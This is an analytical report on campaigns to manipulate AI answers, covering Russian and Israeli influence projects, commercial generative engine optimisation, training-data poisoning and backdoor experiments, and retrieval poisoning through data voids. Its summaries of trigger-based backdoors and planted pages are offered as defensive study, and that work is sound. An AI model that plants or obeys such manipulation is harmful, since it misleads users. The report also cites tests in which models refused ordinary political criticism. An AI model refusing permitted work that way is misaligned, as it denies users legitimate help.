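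The file does not define "train". The agency cannot retrain ChatGPT, so the word may mean pasting articles into conversations or asking chatbots to read them, and it is unclear whether either would have much effect on other users. The 200,000 pages are also less alarming than they sound. At 100 edits a month, staff would change 0.05% of the database each month, so most pages would presumably remain ordinary copies that make the site look like a real encyclopedia. The Armenian version has the same monthly targets, although its database is a quarter of the size, so the targets look more like quotas than estimates of what it would take to change a chatbot's answers.

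The reporters could confirm some of these projects and not others:

| Project | What the leaked files state | What reporters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| German reference site | Over 200,000 pages in the database | Nothing public; the plan does not name the websites |
| Armenian reference site | Over 50,000 pages; a separate proposal predicts 5,000 daily visitors within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia, later suspended |
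| "Training" six AI platforms | 500 times a month for each of the two countries | Nothing |
| Fake think tank | English site launched; German, French and Spanish versions planned | The English site exists, and at least one article distorts the research it summarises |
| Tracker of French opposition figures | 100 people, with 30 to 40 of their posts republished daily | A leaked screenshot shows a dozen people; Bloomberg found similar sites for the UK and Germany |

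The link between the three Armenian sites and the agency is circumstantial but fairly strong. All three were registered in January 2026 and hosted at the same address. The agency's proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the company that hosted one of the sites had an office there. News sites run by a partner of the agency also credited that site for images, even though they were available elsewhere. The provider suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom the agency had worked against, won decisively.

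Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, told Bloomberg that copies of the encyclopedia rarely last, because without many editors they go out of date. That is a good reason to doubt that people will adopt one, but a copy could still influence AI systems, since an assistant that searches for an obscure Armenian politician needs to find only one page. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, thought English-language chatbots might cope but worried about smaller languages, for which developers may have too few specialists to spot manipulative sources.

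The files also give reason to distrust the agency's own figures. An internal assessment credited a false story about Volodymyr Zelensky buying apartments in Dubai with 86 million views, including 10 million from shares by 19 "project contractors". An earlier leak included a promotional video in the style of a film trailer, in which the agency's head wears a "Russian Ideological Troops" hoodie while the screen advertises "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks" (Laine and Morozova, 2024). Leaked plans can also fail. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes another Russian contractor that promised the security service an AI assistant but never delivered a working system.

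Some direct evidence supports the theory that these operations are partly for show. According to one leaked message, the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in, the stronger its image as a global power. After operatives left pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris in 2025, an internal report ended with a long list of the resulting news articles. Coverage that exposes an operation may therefore help its organisers get paid. But a campaign meant to impress the Kremlin can still do harm, and a Serbian court convicted three men over the pigs' heads. The agency may well try to reach AI systems for the same reason it seeks headlines.

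### Israel's American contractors

A contract to promote Israel contains a more explicit statement of intent. American law requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and disclose their agreements. Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, registered the firm Clock Tower X in September 2025. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported that the firm promised in its filing to deliver "GPT framing results" through websites and content. The same contract uses "sentiment movement" to measure the firm's performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. The first agreement was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025, according to Sludge's *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025).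 The money came through Havas, an international advertising group.

Parscale confirmed the aim when the Washington Examiner asked, and said the sites corrected false claims by Iran. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that a company called Market Brew built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best, and the team created nine websites with these features. The Washington Examiner later counted at least 11. *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the network was publishing a coordinated stream of articles about the war within days of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026.

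The sites look independent but disclose who is behind them. In February, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an article arguing for an American-owned nuclear facility in Israel, with a notice that the firm distributes it for the State of Israel. This disclosure distinguishes the project from the Social Design Agency's hidden sites, but it may do little for someone who reads only a chatbot's summary, because the summary can leave it out. Parscale himself says the campaign is aimed at AI, but whether a given article is disinformation depends on whether it is meant to mislead.

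It is unclear from the spending how much of the effort concerns AI. By May 2026 the firm had received over $15 million, according to The Intercept (2026). A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) schedules $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in total, under the label "Digital Advertising", and does not mention GPT. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites but declined to provide data. When Axios tried ChatGPT with wording from one site, the answer cited none of them, and the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. A few manual searches could easily miss occasional use of the sites, but they do not support the team's claim.

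The Hanover Institute for Public Policy appeared in August 2026. Piro, an American advertising firm, runs it for Israel's government advertising agency, again through Havas. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* notes that Piro's filings do not state that the goal is to influence language models. The evidence comes from the institute's website and from Piro's services. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found more than 100 unsigned articles on the site within a month of its launch, each with a question as its headline. A detection tool classed the text of the three articles it checked as entirely AI-written. The site also has an llms.txt file, which is meant to make a website easier for language models to read, and Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization".

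Question headlines are weak evidence of a machine audience, because people type questions into Google too. The llms.txt file is better evidence, although a company could add one to its product manuals for honest reasons. Together with Piro's line of business, these details strongly suggest that AI systems were at least part of the intended audience. Malouf's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* quotes Politico's finding that both ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the site in answer to neutral questions.

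One of the institute's articles, about food restrictions in Gaza, argues that six documents from five organisations are only "a count of assertions", and that a seventh would add nothing new in kind. This objection would be fair if the organisations had copied one another, but the article itself describes each one as gathering its own material and applying its own threshold, which is closer to independent reporting. A model that accepted the argument would give the documents too little weight.

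### Companies that sell places in AI answers

Piro's service belongs to a growing trade in generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means arranging web pages so that AI systems are more likely to cite them. Much of it is ordinary marketing. Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing* describes a Havas tool that ranks brands by how they fare in the answers of ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and others. A company that uses such a tool and learns that its opening hours are hard to find can fix its website without deceiving anyone.

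In 2026, Chinese state television exposed the use of fake web content to manipulate chatbots' recommendations. The Cipher Brief reports that the programme's investigators used a tool called Liqing to flood the web with fake reviews and rankings of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. Chatbots were recommending it within hours, and some still did so a day after the programme revealed the fraud. Liqing and similar tools were sold openly on Chinese shopping platforms and cost roughly $520 to $4,765 for three months. One provider told state media that it had served more than 200 clients and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform.

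This is unusually good evidence that the method can work, because the investigators knew the claim was false and knew who had planted it. It was also an easy case, because nobody else had written about the Apollo-9 and so no genuine reviews competed with the fake ones. A false story about a famous politician would have to compete with thousands of other pages. The provider's guarantee deserves less trust, since at most three rival clients could be in the top three at once.

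Older reputation services can affect AI answers without mentioning AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) that partners at a leading London firm had ordered paid edits to Wikipedia, a key source for chatbots. The clients may have cared only about how their Wikipedia pages looked, but the edits can still affect a model that learns from those pages.

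### Chinese state networks and Ukraine

The evidence on Chinese state-linked networks is much thinner. In *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' transcript of a March 2026 event, Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery argued that authoritarian governments were optimising propaganda for AI and filling a gap left by traditional news outlets. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), from Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that helps EU and NATO governments, covers China and Russia, but its warning about "AI-powered" manipulation largely concerns AI as a tool, not as a target.

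In its audit of training data, DFRLab also found material from Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of firms that run fake news sites favourable to Beijing. This shows that the text was available to developers, much as the Pravda articles were. A pro-Beijing slant in a model's answers is weak evidence of a campaign aimed at AI, because it could come from ordinary state-coordinated media. A contract or planning file like the ones from Clock Tower X and the Social Design Agency would be much stronger evidence.

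The Cipher Brief refers to Ukrainian "counter-operations," but these seem to be a different kind of activity. It describes AI-assisted monitoring and the documentation of evidence, and gives no example of Ukrainians planting false pages for chatbots to find.

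## Can planted text change what a model learns in training?

A planted page has to pass four stages to change a model's answers through training. A crawler has to collect the page, the developer's filters have to keep it, the model has to learn something from it, and what the model learned has to affect its answers. There is good evidence that Chinese state media has passed all four stages, although nobody seems to have aimed it at AI. For the Pravda network's articles, there is evidence only that crawlers collected them.

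### Getting into the archive

Many developers take training text from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new collection of roughly 2 billion items each month. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit from April 2026, searched the archive for known propaganda sites. The archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

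Crawlers can collect the site easily. Like ordinary news sites, it has a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, and a sitemap, which helps them find articles quickly. But the number of pages in the sitemap grew much faster than the number in the archive, so the network gained less from its extra output than one might expect.

Even if all forty thousand pages were in one monthly collection, they would make up only 0.002% of it. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Whether they do depends partly on how many other pages cover the same subjects, which the audit did not measure.

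Glassbridge, the group of firms behind fake news sites favourable to Beijing, mostly kept its articles out of the Common Crawl archive by accident. Its sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's bot does not run JavaScript, so it saved the pages without their articles. DFRLab spot-checked several of the saved pages and found no article text. The archive did capture paid press releases on the same sites in full, because they did not depend on JavaScript.

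### Filtering and memorisation

Before training, Meta removes duplicates, filters pages and scores their quality. To find out what had got through this filtering, DFRLab gave the opening of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, and checked whether it could continue the article. A base model has had no post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives.

In January 2023, the Russian state outlet RT published an article promoting the false story that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. Llama also reproduced a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. The release had appeared on a Glassbridge site, but press releases usually run on many sites, so the model may have learned it from another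 one.

DFRLab ran the same test on Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had collected nearly 10,000 pages from its site "Reliable Russian News" during 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. DFRLab correctly concludes that pages in the archive do not always end up in the training data. Filtering may well explain the result, but models also memorise very little of the text they are trained on. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, cites an estimate that GPT-J, an open model, can reproduce about 1% of its training data. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated. Llama may therefore have been trained on the Doppelgänger pages and learned something from them without memorising their wording.

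DFRLab's test measured only recall, and a model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims as fact. A model that can complete the RT article may also have been trained on fact-checks of the story, and it could draw on either when a user asks about the laboratories.

The test could not settle the question for the Pravda articles. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of the articles, and few large base models are public. DFRLab points out that newer open models may only now be being trained on this material.

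### How much Chinese state text is in the training data?

In six studies published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues followed state text from media archives to AI models' answers. They started with two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

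In the first study, they compared these articles with CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl. A web document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Of about 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Two people checked a sample of pairs and judged that at least 85.6% involved copying, even among pairs just above the threshold.

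Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article, so the 1.64% figure does not measure how much of the text is propaganda. Only about 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site. The researchers think most of the rest reflects standard official language that has spread across the Chinese internet.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, describes state text as 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure includes state text wherever it appears but includes Wikipedia text only from its own web address, leaving out copies on other sites. When the researchers matched Wikipedia articles the same way as state articles, the ratio was about 12.

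### Why the share within a subject matters

State text was much more common on pages about politics. Pages about soccer or the weather matched state text at about the average rate of 1.64%, while pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. A model presumably learns how to describe a Party leader mainly from pages about that leader, so the higher rates are more relevant to its political answers than the average is.

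Suppose a campaign plants *p* pages on a subject that *c* other pages also cover. Its share of the subject is then

*p* / (*p* + *c*).

If a campaign plants 250 pages in a collection of 2 billion, it has supplied one page in 8 million. Its share of the pages on its subject is 0.025% if a million other pages cover that subject, but 25% if only 750 others do, which is slightly more than the highest rate in the Chinese data. Neither share depends on the size of the whole collection. A data void therefore helps a campaign in training much as it does in search.

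A government can also raise its share by removing other people's pages. If a censor deletes 500 of those 750 pages, the 250 planted pages make up half of what is left. China can do this to much of the Chinese-language internet, but Russia cannot delete French newspapers' reports about Ukraine. Results from Chinese state media may therefore overstate what a foreign campaign could achieve with the same number of pages.

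This calculation is crude because it treats every page as equally influential. What a model learns also depends on text about related subjects, so a planted claim may have less effect if it conflicts with everything else in the training data about a country.

### Have commercial models learned it?

Developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state media text in the models' output. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were distinctive of state media and about as many from other Chinese web pages, then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. Five GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-4o, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases nearly exactly, and completed the other phrases at the same or a lower rate.

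The researchers tested whether official prose is so formulaic that a model could guess the endings without having read them. They counted how many ways each opening continued in a large sample of Chinese web pages. Only 6% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The state phrases were generally harder to guess, which makes it more likely that the models had memorised them.

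### Does state text change the answers?

Only the third study changed a model's training data. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched by broad topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then trained each version to follow instructions, using the same mostly English data, and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a baseline model trained without the extra Chinese text.

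After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with the 50% expected if the articles had no effect. After 64,000 articles, the differences were easy to see. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the baseline model and the version trained on web pages said it was, but the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country and used the Party's phrase "people's democracy".

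Other answers changed less. The baseline model already described local elections in China as fair and just "to a certain extent", and the version trained on scripted news dropped that qualification. The version trained on ordinary web pages also called the elections fair, and wrongly described the electoral system as multi-party.

All three kinds of Chinese text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect came from training on more Chinese text of any kind. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on broadly similar topics, so something about the scripts also seems to matter, perhaps their consistent wording.

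A real campaign may need to plant more than 6,400 articles. The model was trained on them in one block after the rest of its pretraining, and the researchers acknowledge that text used late in training probably has more influence. Planted articles on the web would usually be scattered among billions of other pages. Later training can also weaken the effect, which shrank when the researchers translated the instruction-training data into Chinese. The experiment, which they repeated successfully with Llama 3.1 8B, shows that state text can change a model's answers, but it does not measure how much such text has changed the answers of commercial models.

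### The same question in two languages

The effect in the Llama experiment was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share few characters with it. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they should also favour China's government more in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers, translated into one language so that they could not tell which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, or about chance.

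The researchers used a language model as the judge so they could test more systems. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was wider for each company's larger model, so scale alone does not seem to solve the problem.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from ChatGPT logs and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the gap appeared again.

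The sixth looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. This makes it easier to link a language to one government's control of the media. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favour its government and leaders when answering in its language rather than in English. For countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little, or were slightly less favourable in the local language.

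### What else could explain the pattern?

The researchers tested whether some languages simply produce more favourable answers about any government by asking about the United States and China in the 37 languages. The relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. Languages from less free countries did produce somewhat more favourable answers about China, which the theory does not directly predict.

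The English answers might also be the unusual ones, for instance if English-language writers are especially critical of authoritarian governments. When the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, they got similar results for every model except Claude Sonnet, whose results changed with Chinese.

Differences in what ordinary people write are harder to rule out. Vietnamese writers may praise their government out of conviction or fear, and censors may have removed criticism before any crawler arrived. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state control of the media, so it does not undermine their main conclusion. But it means the 37-country comparison cannot show how much of the effect comes from text that a government planted, and only the Llama experiment isolates the scripted articles.

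Later training is another possible cause. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test in which the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch.

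Those refusals look more like caution about local law than praise absorbed from state newspapers. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can remove this caution or never introduce it. The Board measured refusals rather than tone, so its results do not contradict those of Waight and colleagues. But an answer that suits a government does not prove that the model learned from that government's media.

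### Do the results hold for newer models?

The commercial models in the *Nature* paper were old by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated several of the tests on newer ones and put the results on the paper's companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again finds that lower press freedom goes with more favourable answers in the local language.

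The reruns leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. In the original tests, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. The change mattered more for the newer models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the Chinese-English test in at least one language and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. Leaving those questions out gives a cleaner measure of tone but misses any influence a government has on what models refuse to discuss.

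Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a slant that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable, and it was the most pro-China model in both languages. An earlier DeepSeek model, R1, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts. A slant this consistent may come more from decisions by the developer, which operates under Chinese regulation, than from the web pages that every company collects.

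The newer models also completed more of the state-media phrases, but *Memorization Evidence* lists two changes in the method. The researchers now accept a match anywhere in the answer, which can only raise the rate, and they tell the newer models to continue the text without comment. The new rates therefore can't be read as a direct increase on the original 3% to 10%.

In Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect future attempts. In the paper, they suggest that an institution will have the most influence if it produces a large amount of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country. The Pravda network's English site meets only the first of these conditions, at best. Its sites in smaller languages may be a greater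 concern, particularly where state outlets already supply much of the available text, as they do in Uyghur.

### What the 250-document experiment showed

Deliberately planted text is easier to study when researchers control the whole training run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this on an unusually large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned).

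They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The intended behaviour was to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

One hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every size of model. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had read over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents mattered, rather than their share of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

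I think this is consistent with the finding that a claim has to compete with other text on its subject, though the two seem to conflict, because there is no other text about an invented trigger.

Only the poisoned documents contain the trigger, so the attacker supplies all the text on that "subject" however much clean text the developer adds. But with a real political subject, a larger collection usually brings more honest reporting as well.

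That is one reason the experiment is weak evidence about political beliefs. Another is that ordinary users would never type the trigger. An attacker could use a politician's name instead, but the name would also appear in thousands of clean documents that train the model to behave normally. Gibberish is also useless for persuasion, and a model can learn to produce it without learning a false claim or making that claim consistent with anything else it has learned.

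The researchers also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. During fine-tuning, they taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage. These behaviours are more purposeful than gibberish, but they still depend on a trigger.

The study does not support DFRLab's much broader reading of it. DFRLab says that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of "very large" and "highly capable" models, and that only complete retraining can repair the damage. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of the Llama model in DFRLab's own audit, and the poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor,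 and the researchers suggest that such training may eventually remove some backdoors altogether. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

The 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl cover many subjects and share no trigger, so the study's figure of 250 documents doesn't show that the network has planted as many as it needs. The study still gives developers a good reason not to dismiss a small set of planted pages merely because the rest of the collection is huge.

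### Planting false claims without a trigger

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary disinformation by replacing a small part of a training dataset with false medical claims. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful output rose by 4.8%. A language model wrote the 2,000 articles they needed for about $5. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

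Here the training data contained a large amount of accurate writing about vaccines alongside the false claims. The researchers used eight times as many planted documents as the gibberish experiment needed and got a modest change instead of a nearly complete one. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but the smaller change is what we would expect if accurate text on the same subject protects a model. A modest change could still matter in a product with many users.

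Other researchers have tried to make a model treat one chosen falsehood as true. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they use AI to write many documents that take the false claim for granted, then train an existing model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that models trained this way often applied the implanted claim to related questions and kept to it when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were much more fragile.

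An invented detail about an obscure official would probably be easier to implant than a claim that a well-known war never happened. But these researchers, like those who trained Llama on Chinese news, had the advantage of choosing what the model was trained on and when. Someone who publishes the same documents on the web cannot stop a developer from filtering them out or training the model on rebuttals alongside them.

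## Can planted pages change what an assistant finds on the web?

In 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the story as fact, he recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. This was retrieval poisoning, because the assistants had found the false page when they searched, though most people who do it have serious aims.

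Germain also invented some traffic officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist. But when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the hot dog champion, the AI answer still gave the title to Germain. His first article had faced no competition, but by the time hers appeared, he had written about his experiment for the BBC and a few blogs had mentioned it. He thinks this attention kept him ahead.

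### Data voids

This weakness is older than chatbots. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines a data void as a search term with little or no relevant material, or only material that is "deeply problematic". One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of automatic listings from weather and property sites. Anyone who wrote about the place could have reached the first page fairly easily.

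Breaking news can suddenly create a data void, a search topic with little reliable coverage. Few people had ever searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit quickly tied the town and the gunman to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, and within hours the false link had reached the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline short, so readers saw only the accusation. Reliable coverage was similarly scarce in the first hours after the strike on the Kyiv monastery.

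A void can also depend on wording. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a search for "black on white crime" had changed him. Few websites outside white supremacist circles used that phrase, so the search led him to white supremacist pages. Plenty of reliable material about crime existed, but it used other words. A user who has picked up a campaign's vocabulary can also encounter a void on a subject that newspapers cover every day.

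A void can also be full of pages if those pages are "deeply problematic". Many pages discuss accounting software, for example, but many of them were written by people selling it. Germain cites a study of requests for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

According to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), search engines at the time of the original research never indicated that there was too little information, because their designers had built them to return something. An assistant that must answer from whatever it finds has the same problem, and its answer also hides the evidence. Someone who searches for Harrold-Oklaunion can see that the results are mostly weather listings, but an assistant's fluent paragraph looks much the same whether it draws on one page or fifty.

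Assistants can also find useful information in some data voids where a person would miss it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish page had debunked. A chatbot found the page and summarised it in English.

### What has to go right for the planter

A planted page changes an assistant's answer only if the user's question matches the planted text, reliable coverage is missing, the search returns the page, and the model accepts the page's claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, give a similar list of conditions. They argue that data voids (gaps in reliable coverage) explain most chatbot references to the Pravda network better than grooming (planting text to influence models) does.

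Let *m* be the probability that a question matches the planted text, *v* the probability that reliable coverage is then missing, *r* the probability that the search then returns the page, and *a* the probability that the model then accepts it. The chance that the planted claim reaches the answer is

*m* × *v* × *r* × *a*.

As a made-up example, suppose one question in a hundred about a war matches a planted story, one in ten of those lacks reliable coverage, the search returns the planted page half the time, and the model repeats its claim one time in five. The claim then appears in one answer in 10,000. But if the user asks about a name the campaign invented, the first three probabilities are all close to 1, and the claim appears in about one answer in five. Results from real tests can differ this much simply because some researchers take their questions from a campaign's own stories.

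Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes a campaign that used a name with little written about it online. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen. No such instructor existed. Online, the name had previously referred to an obscure Danish immigrant to the United States in the nineteenth century. The search service You.com and Meta's chatbot both repeated the story. When NewsGuard, Sadeghi's employer, asked leading chatbots about the Bucha massacre, which reporters had covered in many languages, all except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity.

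An invented name is also easy to refute. The Danish military told NewsGuard that it had no F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen, and once that denial is online, a search can return it instead of the false story. Planting a story therefore works best in the first hours or days, before a denial appears, or in a language in which nobody publishes one. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data that AI companies can use to filter such stories, but the Danish case is easy to check.

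### Laboratory attacks and the live web

Early laboratory experiments made the attacker's job much easier than it is on the web. *I can make your LLM believe what I want*, a blog post about this research, describes an attack that achieved a 97% success rate by adding five malicious texts to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones.

The size of the database gave little protection because a model reads only the few texts that its search tool returns. If the tool returns five, an attacker can fill all five places with texts that closely match the question. But the attacker in this experiment could put texts straight into the database, which is a realistic threat to a company whose assistant searches documents that many people can edit. On the open web, a search company has to discover the page, index it and rank it above competing pages. Germain managed this with a single article, but only on subjects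 that nobody else had written about.

Later researchers have studied ordinary-looking web pages. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tests defences against pages that use generative engine optimisation to spread a chosen falsehood. Existing safeguards were largely ineffective, but a lightweight defence substantially reduced the attacks' success with little loss of usefulness. Developers can therefore at least partly control the fourth probability, *a*.

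### How models weigh sources

In 2025 an article in the newsletter Marcus on AI argued that chatbots lacked a simple form of reasoning that might have stopped mass-produced propaganda from reaching their answers. Newer assistants sometimes do reason about where a claim comes from. In the July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that nobody had publicly audited them.

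In the same test, Meta AI did much worse with a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had gone to France for medical treatment had stayed there illegally. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published nothing of the kind. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. The chatbot warned only in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. It detected that the story had a single source but misidentified that source. A list of trusted outlets would not have helped, because *Le Point* would presumably be on it.

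Chatbots can also flag a claim as doubtful without explaining what kind of site it came from. Alyukov and colleagues collected 34 answers that cited Pravda sites in April 2025. Only four used the links to support false claims. Of the rest, about two-thirds either warned that the claims were unverified or connected them to known disinformation outlets, but about a third presented the Pravda pages as some of several "conflicting reports". Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

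NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. The pages may have misled the model. But a search for an obscure story will tend to return more state media and leave the model with less to check the story against, so the same pattern would appear even if the model weighed each page equally well.

Models check facts much better when someone else has selected good evidence for them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that web search improved chatbots' fact-checking unevenly. OpenAI's models improved moderately and often cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact, while Google's rarely found useful citations. When the researchers instead supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, performance improved greatly. Much of the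 difficulty therefore seems to be finding the right page. Caulfield asks the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, which he says usually produces a better answer.

### One source that looks like many

At 18:08 on 22 July 2026, a Russian-language Telegram channel claimed that Politico had reported an EU refusal to import Armenian tomatoes. Politico had published no such report, and Russia, not the EU, had banned them. Eight minutes later the claim appeared in English on X, from an account with almost 800,000 followers. Grigoryan, Gigitashvili and Gelava (2026), in *How a false story about Armenian tomatoes spread in 18 languages*, counted 197 posts making the claim by the following day, and it had reached 18 languages within 29 hours.

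They were tracing social media posts, not chatbot answers, but the case shows how an assistant could be misled. A search on the second day could have returned the same invented claim in Korean, Vietnamese and English from accounts with no visible connection. The claim was also falsely credited to Politico, so a system that traced it to its named source would have arrived at a reputable outlet.

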